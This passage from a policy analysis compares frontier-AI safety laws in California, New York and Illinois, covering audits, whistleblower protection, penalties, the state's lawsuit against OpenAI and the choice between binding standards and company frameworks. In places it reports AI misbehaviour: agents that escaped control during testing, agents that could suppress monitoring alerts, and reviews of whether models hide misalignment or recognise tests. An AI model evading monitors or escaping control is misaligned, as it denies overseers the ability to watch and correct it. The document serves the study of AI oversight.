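The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions, on the same grounds as for its other documents.

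The text gives state officials access to the report on request, but only "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to sometimes obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit.

An unfavorable audit carries no penalty in itself. The attorney general can use it to decide what to investigate, and can sue a company for deviating from its framework, which is a violation. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

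### New York has no audit requirement

New York's RAISE Act does not require audits in its March 2026 version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Summaries of the act differ on this point. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among the duties, but it describes the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, which *S. 8828* replaced.

New York, like California, requires companies to disclose information about outside review in both the framework and each transparency report. A company that used no outside reviewers would apparently have to disclose that, but could still release the model. Latham & Watkins finds "no analog in California or New York law" to the Illinois audit, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states.

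Requiring an audit would also stretch the new AI office's power to write rules, because reporting something is different from hiring someone to check it. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 to require third-party verification, which suggests that the law doesn't already require it.

### What does the auditor compare the company with?

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with shared accounting rules. Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription in January for $3 million, paid upfront. Under US accounting rules, it normally counts $1 million as revenue each year because it provides the service evenly over three years. If it reports $3 million in the first year, the auditor can point to the rule it broke, and another competent auditor would very likely agree.

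The Illinois auditor works from the act's list of procedures and the framework that the company wrote. Suppose one developer promises four weeks of outside testing before each release but tests for three, while its competitor promises "appropriate" testing and tests for an afternoon. The audit would report a material deviation for the first developer and no deviation for the competitor. A reader who compared the two audits would wrongly conclude that the competitor was safer.

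Financial audits don't set a limit either. A company can lose a lot of money and still get a clean opinion, as long as its accounts show the loss. But investors can compare that loss with other companies' losses because the companies all follow the same accounting rules. An Illinois audit can confirm that a developer ran a test and reported the score accurately, but it doesn't make the score comparable with other developers' scores.

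A closer comparison is the SOC 2 report, in which accountants assess how a technology company protects its customers' data. The company designs its own controls, and the auditor checks whether they meet criteria published by the accountants' professional body. Big customers often insist on seeing the report before they buy. This suggests that an audit can be useful when the company chooses the methods, provided that someone else has specified what they must achieve.

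The Illinois audit would still catch some important failures. An auditor can check whether a promised test took place, whether the required people approved a release, and whether the published summary matches the internal result. Outsiders usually have to take these things on trust. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have established which safeguards OpenAI had in place on the release date, but not what an ambiguous sentence in its policy meant.

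### Efforts to write audit standards

The Illinois act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are a specific set of rules on matters such as planning, evidence and independence. They could guide an AI auditor on how much evidence to collect, but they don't cover how to evaluate whether a model can help with a weapon. The act doesn't direct any agency to write AI audit standards or to license auditors.

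The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, describes the policies, roles and reviews that make up a company's AI management system. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those systems. Together they make certification more consistent. But they apply to every kind of company that builds or uses AI, and a certificate doesn't mean that a particular model is below a danger threshold.

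In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four assurance levels for audits of frontier developers. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest involves continuous checking that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Although such a scale wouldn't define how much risk is acceptable, it would help readers of an Illinois audit report interpret "substantially complied", a finding that could rest on a week of reading documents or on months of access.

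The evaluation group METR now discloses in its reviews of AI companies whether the company redacted anything and whether the conclusions depended heavily on the redacted material. An audit law could easily require the same disclosure. Illinois requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, but doesn't require the auditor to explain how important the redacted material was.

### What METR could and could not conclude

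METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public example of outside experts checking a developer's safety case. The reviews were voluntary, and METR assessed whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion, which is a harder question than the Illinois auditor will have to answer.

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI models automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low.

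The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. Its argument about misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. Others cover the chance that safeguards would prevent the harm. The section also lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

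Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

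An invented calculation helps to explain how METR could agree with the conclusion and still reject much of the argument. Suppose reviewers can't rule out a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, or a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. If they are confident that a misaligned model has only a 1% chance of being capable of a catastrophe, then:

0.20 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.1%

Now suppose the next model is much more capable and the 1% becomes 50%. The result rises to 5%, even though the model's alignment and the safeguards are unchanged. A finding of low risk that depends on limited ability can therefore stop being true with the next release, which may be only months away, so a yearly audit could easily miss the change.

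METR based its October review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while the company reviewed the document. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing such a critical document to be published.

METR has since had much more access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also gave them company computers and desks.

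METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on that near-employee access, agreed in November that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it found it plausible, though not certain, that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automating research. An Illinois auditor would face the same uncertainty if a framework tied a safeguard to such a threshold, and would have to decide whether not applying the safeguard was a deviation from the framework.

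Readers outside the company could check very little of this. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, and Illinois developers will be able to redact such information as trade secrets. Published audits may therefore often contain only a conclusion and a description of what was redacted.

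METR's independence is also in dispute. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because accountants with similar ties would probably have to recuse themselves, METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

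METR's published criticism of Anthropic in May and again in October, when the company could have blocked the review, partly answers this concern. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a company that can withdraw access may never need to use a veto. Illinois solves this by making access a legal right. Its ban doesn't cover social ties, only financial interests, though the auditor must disclose other conflicts in the report.

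### Employees who report problems

An auditor comes once a year and sees what is in the company's records, but employees may know about a skipped test the day it happens. Whistleblower rules could therefore matter more to enforcement than their small share of the laws' text suggests.

California and Illinois protect "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't retaliate against these employees or use a contract to silence them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the state's act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

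Large developers must also set up an internal channel that lets employees make reports anonymously. They must send the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their officers and directors, but must not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

The protection for reporting a violation is easier to use than the one for reporting a danger. If a company promised outside testing in its framework and then cut it short, an employee who knows this has a clear violation to report. If the company promised only "appropriate" testing, the employee would have to argue that the shortcut created a substantial danger, which would put their career at much greater risk. Vague frameworks therefore make both whistleblowers and auditors less effective.

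In California, an employee who sues over retaliation must show that their whistleblower report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons even without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized information about whistleblower reports each year, which may be the first public indication of how often staff at these companies think something has gone wrong.

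The definition of covered employees leaves out many people who might notice a problem, such as an engineer who maintains the servers and sees agents reaching the internet. Illinois partly fixes this by amending its general Whistleblower Act, which now forbids any employer from retaliating against any employee who in good faith reports a violation of the AI law. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report that their company has broken the law.

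Illinois also seems to have made a drafting mistake. The act exempts employee reports made under "Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers something else. Officials will presumably still try to treat these reports as confidential, but an employee deciding whether to come forward would want the reference fixed.

New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees have to rely on the state's general labor law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. That law doesn't require an AI company to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

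### How large are the penalties?

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Who can sue for these penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Fine for a missing or false disclosure statement | No such filing | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
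| Does the law provide for a court order to stop a release? | No | No | No |

New York's maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million before the March amendment, ten times the current amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The main penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue breaks the law if it fails to report an incident, but the law sets no fine for that failure.

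For a company just over the revenue line, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue:

$1 million / $500 million = 0.2%

The leading developers are far larger. OpenAI's annualized revenue was above $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of that, or about 26 minutes of revenue. The European Union's AI Act instead allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for providers of general-purpose models, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

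Suppose skipping two weeks of promised testing would bring forward $50 million in sales. A company that cared only about money would skip the tests even if it was certain to get caught and pay the maximum for one violation. It might also publish a false summary of the tests and a false statement about complying with its framework. Even if an Illinois court treated those two statements as later violations, all three violations could cost at most $7 million, still much less than $50 million.

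None of the laws defines how to count violations. Releasing a model without a promised safeguard could be one violation, or one for each day the model is available. Under the daily count, a $1 million penalty would grow to $90 million after 90 days. Each state's attorney general therefore has reason to argue for the daily count, but the text doesn't clearly support it. Legislators did write a daily fine for the disclosure statement, which suggests they could have written one here if they had wanted to.

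A fine is rarely the only consequence. A lawsuit can expose internal documents, worry customers and investors, and provide evidence for other plaintiffs. For a company that markets itself as careful, a public finding that it broke its own safety promises could easily cost more than $1 million. These effects depend on publicity and the market, and would be smaller for a lesser-known developer.

### Can a court stop a release?

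None of the three AI laws provides for a court order to block the release of a dangerous model. The attorney general sues for money after the violation. Even a large developer that operates in New York or Illinois without the required disclosure statement faces only two listed sanctions, the daily fine and any unpaid fees.

Other laws may fill the gap. The New York and Illinois acts both leave remedies under existing law in place. New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop repeated illegal acts by a business, and California's can do so under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under one of these older statutes, a court could issue an order against a developer that kept breaking its framework. The order would probably require the developer to follow the framework, which would help only if the framework's commitments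 were good.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known so far, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. The largest enforcement action against a frontier developer over AI safety is based on the older statutes.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly through the Unfair Competition Law, because a violation of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" business practice under that law. But Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged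 cybersecurity failures* (2026) doesn't list SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million among the remedies.

It makes sense that the state sued under older statutes rather than SB 53. State officials had already decided that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in, which would make a claim about late reporting awkward. The older statutes also let the state seek more. According to Xinhua, it wants orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants.

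That penalty sounds tiny, but the total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents, the maximum for both defendants would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it instead counted a million users who saw a misleading safety statement, the maximum would be $5 billion. A judge would be very unlikely to award that much, but in 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law and a related advertising law.

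The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This resembles the main violation in SB 53, which is failing to follow the framework a company publishes under the law, though a company's internal policies may differ from that framework.

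OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, by the state's count. Many of the incidents may never have been reportable under SB 53 because of its injury requirement. The state learned the number through an investigation, in which it served a subpoena on September 30. It complains that OpenAI answered mostly with public information and redacted documents. An auditor with a legal right to unredacted records might have found the incidents sooner, if the company had logged them.

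OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since July. The state uses some of the company's own disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts. Companies may become less candid if their disclosures are used as evidence against them. But withholding information is also risky, because the state is also suing over what it says OpenAI concealed.

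To win on the fraud claim, the state needs to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people. It can do this without measuring how dangerous the models were, for example by showing that OpenAI promised constant monitoring but nobody read the logs. The nuisance claim is less predictable. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as polluting a river. California courts have extended the idea to makers of lead paint, but the state would be asking a judge to apply it to the risk from experiments inside a company's own computers.

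If the state wins, the judge may have to decide what adequate safeguards are. For instance, an order could forbid OpenAI from testing hacking agents on machines with any route to the internet. An outsider could check compliance with such an order more easily than with most of what SB 53 requires. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would be setting the standard after an incident rather than the legislature setting it beforehand.

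### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity. SB 53 is not among the laws the article describes, and the nonprofits could not collect its penalties because only the attorney general can.

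To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits, like any private plaintiff, must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organizations in 2023, when it held that staff time spent responding to a threat to an organization's mission can count as such a loss. The nonprofits would still have to show that developing these models is unfair or unlawful.

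They are asking for far more than the attorney general is. Bonta accepts in his suit that OpenAI will go on building advanced models, and he asks for safer methods. A judge who wanted to halt development at five companies would need a reason to treat it as unlawful even though SB 53, which the legislature passed a year earlier, allows it if companies publish and follow a framework. The judge would also have to decide when development could resume, and SB 53 sets no safety level for that.

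## Should the law fix safety standards now?

A company can comply with every US law on frontier models and still release a dangerous one. Its tests might show that a new model gives beginners real help in making a pathogen. Under SB 53, the company could publish an accurate summary of that result and release the model the same day, as long as its own framework allowed it. An auditor in Illinois would report no deviation from that framework. A competitor that held back a similar model would lose sales and get no legal benefit.

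On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, asking for the government, rather than AI companies, to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed and published the letter. The signatories also want mandatory independent audits and a federal law that lets states go further. They cite that summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts, and argue that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep their own safety commitments.

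The signatories range from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They also include some backers of the transparency laws, who clearly don't think transparency is enough. Two of them, Encode and the Secure AI Project, had sponsored SB 53 a year earlier, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Another, Alex Bores, sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly.

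The letter doesn't propose a limit, name a test or suggest which agency should set the standards. This gap matters because much of the case against binding standards is that nobody could write good ones today. But the signatories mainly care about who decides, and a government can decide without a numerical limit. American nuclear plants needed a federal license for about three decades before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its numerical safety goals. During that time, regulators could refuse a license even though they hadn't agreed on an acceptable probability of an accident.

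### The case for open duties

Opponents of fixing standards now argue that tests of dangerous abilities are still immature, and that a number in a statute would soon be outdated. If legislators set a limit on a hacking benchmark at a level only the best model could reach, most new models might exceed it a year later. Developers might also train their models to score just below the limit. And regulators know less about a model than its developer, who works with it for months before anyone else sees it.

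Legal theorists have studied this choice in other fields. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of two kinds of law. Kaplow calls a speed limit a "rule" and a duty to drive with reasonable care a "standard", so a numerical safety standard for AI would be a rule in this sense. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides afterward what reasonable care required.

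Rules typically cost more to write. Open duties cost more to use, because each company has to work out what the law expects and each court has to decide whether the company got it right. A rule is therefore cheaper overall when:

number of uses × saving per use > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose a good numerical limit costs $20 million to develop and saves $500,000 in legal and expert work on each model release, so it pays for itself after 40 releases. If companies release 20 covered models a year, a limit that lasts five years saves $50 million. A limit that goes out of date after one year saves only $10 million, which is less than it cost to develop. On cost alone, the speed of AI progress is a good argument for open duties.

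Kaplow's other main point, which favors rules, is that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out in advance what it requires. This matters more for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. If a court decides only after an epidemic what reasonable care required, its decision comes too late for the people the duty was meant to protect.

### When does making companies plan work?

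SB 53 is an example of management-based regulation, in which the government makes companies plan for a public goal but leaves most of the plan's content to them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares this approach with two alternatives. A regulator can require a result, as it does for cars, if it can easily measure the harm or a good proxy for it. It can require particular equipment or methods if companies all work in much the same way and their technology is stable. If neither condition holds, requiring companies to plan has the best chance of working, because they know the most about their own operations.

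Frontier AI fits this last case fairly well. The harm is rare and hard to measure, and the technology changes every year. But the leading developers train similar models in similar ways, so some specific requirements could suit all of them, such as a rule that hacking tests must run on machines with no route to the internet.

However, Coglianese and Lazer add the condition that, in most cases, the government must be able to judge whether a company's plan is good, check whether the company carries it out, and punish the company if it doesn't. If officials can't evaluate the planning, companies will probably write plans that minimize their own costs instead of maximizing the benefit to society.

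Their model of the company's decision is simple. A company that has made a plan will carry it out if:

M + P₂ > 0

M is what the company gains from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan costs more than it earns. P₂ is the expected penalty for not carrying it out, which is the chance of getting caught times the fine. Suppose a promised safeguard would cost the company $5 million more than it earns. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too low to change the company's decision. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum fine of $10 million, which would have been enough if the chance of getting caught were more than 50%.

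Penalties for not following a plan can also discourage companies from looking for problems. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a company thinks there is a 10% chance that planning will uncover a $1 million saving, and a 10% chance that it will uncover a problem the government will make the company spend $2 million to fix:

10% × $1 million − 10% × $2 million = −$100,000

The company is better off not planning. Similarly, an AI developer whose framework requires an expensive safeguard if a test gives a certain result has a reason to choose an easy test. Requiring every developer to use the same test would remove much of that incentive, even if the law set no pass mark.

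Food safety rules combine the two approaches. Federal rules require meat and poultry plants to identify the points in processing where they can eliminate a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Plants must set their own limit at each point and keep records that the Department of Agriculture can inspect. The department also added its own limits for E. coli and Salmonella. These couldn't replace the plants' own controls, because inspectors test only a few samples and the meat sometimes ships before the lab results arrive.

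Weaker duties sometimes work too. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to follow the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. But many such projects save the company money, and a safeguard that delays a valuable model is less likely to do so. Coglianese also cautions in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance* that these strategies don't always change companies' performance much.

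By this theory, California had good reason to choose open duties but didn't give itself the means to make them work. No official can reject a weak framework, no outsider has to check whether the company follows it, and the penalty is small. Illinois comes closer because it requires an audit, although the auditor doesn't judge whether the framework is any good.

### California's vetoed duty of care

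California's legislature first tried to regulate the outcome. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) passed in August 2024 by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to Bustamante. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If a model posed such a risk, developers could not have released it or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

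The bill didn't define "unreasonable" with a number. It listed four things for a court to consider:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

None of these would have settled a case alone. This was a standard in Kaplow's terms, so companies would have learned exactly what it required only as courts decided cases. The main difference from SB 53 is that a developer could not have passed simply by following a lax protocol, because the court would also have judged the protocol.

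| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty about the outcome | Reasonable care, and no release at an unreasonable risk | None |
| How specific the company's plan must be | Specific enough for a third party to check compliance | The company describes its "approach" |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of assessments and results |
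| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Court orders | The attorney general could ask for one | No provision |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, the 10% penalty would have been $100 million. The requirements for plans and test records may matter more for measurement than the penalty, because they would have ruled out much of the vague language in today's frameworks and let a second team check a company's results.

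In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He nevertheless agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wanted severe consequences for bad actors to be "clear and enforceable".

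Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a statement on the California State Senate website that the message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also rejected the suggestion that the bill was not based on evidence, and pointed out that companies' voluntary commitments cannot be enforced.

The complaint about size can't have been decisive by itself. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how people use them. A crude threshold is easier to accept when the law imposes light duties, because covering the wrong model then does less harm. The complaint about evidence was stronger, because in 2024 a judge deciding whether a model's risk was unreasonable would have had little to rely on except experts who disagreed.

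### From the veto to a transparency law

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others would help the state develop "responsible guardrails", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The resulting working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and legislators rewrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations.

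The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says it faced an "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. Safeguards based on weak evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if legislators wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in AI capabilities may leave no time to act. Transparency seems to avoid this dilemma, because it imposes little burden if the danger is exaggerated and produces evidence if the danger is real. The committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans.

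The working group had asked for independent risk assessment as well as transparency, calling both "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare", according to MultiState. In July 2025, the committee added a yearly audit requirement to the bill. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. That version would also have required companies to disclose how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, and to explain any decision to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk.

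Legislators had removed most of this by September. To address opponents' concerns, they dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also made companies' assessments of their internal models confidential. The duty of care remains only in the findings at the start of the act, where the legislature observes that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" (AGORA's copy).

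These cuts weaken the argument for learning before setting standards. Legislators who want to set a limit in a few years will need comparable test results from different companies and records of near misses, but SB 53 will produce little of either. California could have required more measurement without deciding how much risk was acceptable.

### New York's release ban

New York's legislature also passed a duty based on outcomes. Under the original RAISE Act, a large developer could not release a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (quoted in JD Supra). Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in one of several ways similar to those in California's law. The act did not define "unreasonable risk", so regulators or courts would have had to decide what it meant.

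Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, said in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that such duties are "fundamentally different" from duties only to describe risks. A company can comply with a disclosure law by accurately describing a large risk, but the same description might have been evidence against it under the ban.

The ban never took effect because the March 2026 amendment removed it, along with other provisions that differed from California's. Cooley describes the amended law as focusing on transparency and reporting instead of "prescriptive deployment restrictions". Matching California makes compliance simpler for developers, but it also means that nobody can learn from New York whether the stricter rule would have worked.

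### Europe also lets companies choose the limit

The European Union's AI Act, often described as the strict alternative, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can contest this presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold without new legislation. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate and secure them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

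The act doesn't set a maximum level of danger either. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Under the code, each developer defines its own risk tiers and criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. This resembles SB 53, but the code has stricter conditions. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a level that the model has not yet reached. The developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and may not go ahead with a model if it finds the risk unacceptable. The developer must also give the Commission's AI Office its framework and a safety report on each model.

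The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that picks a criterion that is far too lax therefore risks an objection from an official who has the power to act on it, which no American state official has.

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until a year later, and models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to fine for about four months, so it is too early to tell how strictly it will judge companies' acceptance criteria.

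### Letting an agency set the numbers

Legislators can require a limit and tell an agency to set it and keep it up to date, instead of writing a number into the statute or leaving it to companies. In car safety, for example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration changed the head-injury limit without needing a vote in Congress.

An early version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to issue "guidance, standards, and best practices sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Bustamante reports that Wiener removed the division in August 2024 in response to industry advice. The final bill still had a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but the state's regulations would mainly have covered compute thresholds and audits, not how dangerous a model could be.

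One difficulty is that a federal rule with public comment often takes more than a year. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think government licensing of AI models could be lawful but warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for it. A statute could help by setting a temporary limit that applies until the agency replaces it, as the 2023 executive order did with its compute threshold. It could also let the agency change a test quickly and take comments afterward.

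The agency also needs clear authority. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency can't claim a power of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly granted it. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of Agriculture's Salmonella limit exceeded the department's authority, partly because the limit counted bacteria already on the meat when it reached the plant. An AI agency with only a general instruction to "ensure safety" could lose a similar case if it set a maximum score on a hacking test.

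Developers might also argue that limits on releasing a model violate their freedom of speech, which is an unsettled question. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept a licensing system with proper procedures even if it did restrict speech.

An agency's staff would also need to understand what they are regulating. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 government audit that found food inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate plants' safety plans, and those plants were far simpler than a frontier model. Private experts could help. A California bill analyzed by the Senate Judiciary Committee would have the attorney general designate outside bodies to certify AI models, after deciding whether each body's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". That would bring in expertise quickly.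 But if developers could choose among certifiers, the certifiers would have a reason to be lenient, and the attorney general would still have to decide what "acceptable" meant.

The most promising approach is probably to set testing procedures first. An agency could soon specify which tests every large developer must run, how many times, and how to report the results. It could then add a limit for one danger at a time, once the results showed that the test for it was reliable enough. In the meantime, the agency would need the power to reject a framework that was plainly too weak, or companies would have little reason to take the interim period seriously.

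### Disagreements about facts and about values

Evidence could narrow the part of the dispute that is about facts. The two sides disagree about how well today's tests predict harm, whether a government agency could keep up with the technology, and how far a developer's own interests already push it toward safety. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that those interests are sometimes strong, but the break-in at Hugging Face suggests they are not always enough. The first Illinois audits may help by showing how often companies depart from their own frameworks.

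Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence. A regulator can make two mistakes: holding back a safe model or allowing a dangerous one. Suppose the first mistake costs D and the second costs L. If the regulator wants to minimize the expected loss, it should hold back a model when the chance that it is dangerous is greater than:

D / (D + L)

If delaying a safe model costs $1 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs $99 billion, delay is the better choice when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. If the dangerous release costs only $9 billion, that cutoff rises to 10%. The cutoff depends heavily on how much weight people give to lives lost, delayed medical advances, and falling behind China, which no benchmark can settle. Current tests also can't reliably distinguish a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 10% chance, so people with different values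 can each find support in the same results.

The two sides also disagree about who has the right to choose the cutoff. The Senate letter objects to companies setting the rules for their own products, and that objection would apply even if a company chose the same limit as a regulator. People who live near a nuclear plant don't set its safety goals, but they can vote for the officials who oversee the regulator. The public has no such influence over an AI company's safety committee. Defenders of open duties can reply that a bad limit is no better for coming from an elected government, and that a government with the power to approve models could abuse it. The secret federal reviews of 2026 make the worry about abuse harder to dismiss.

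## What would the bills in Congress change, and would state laws survive?

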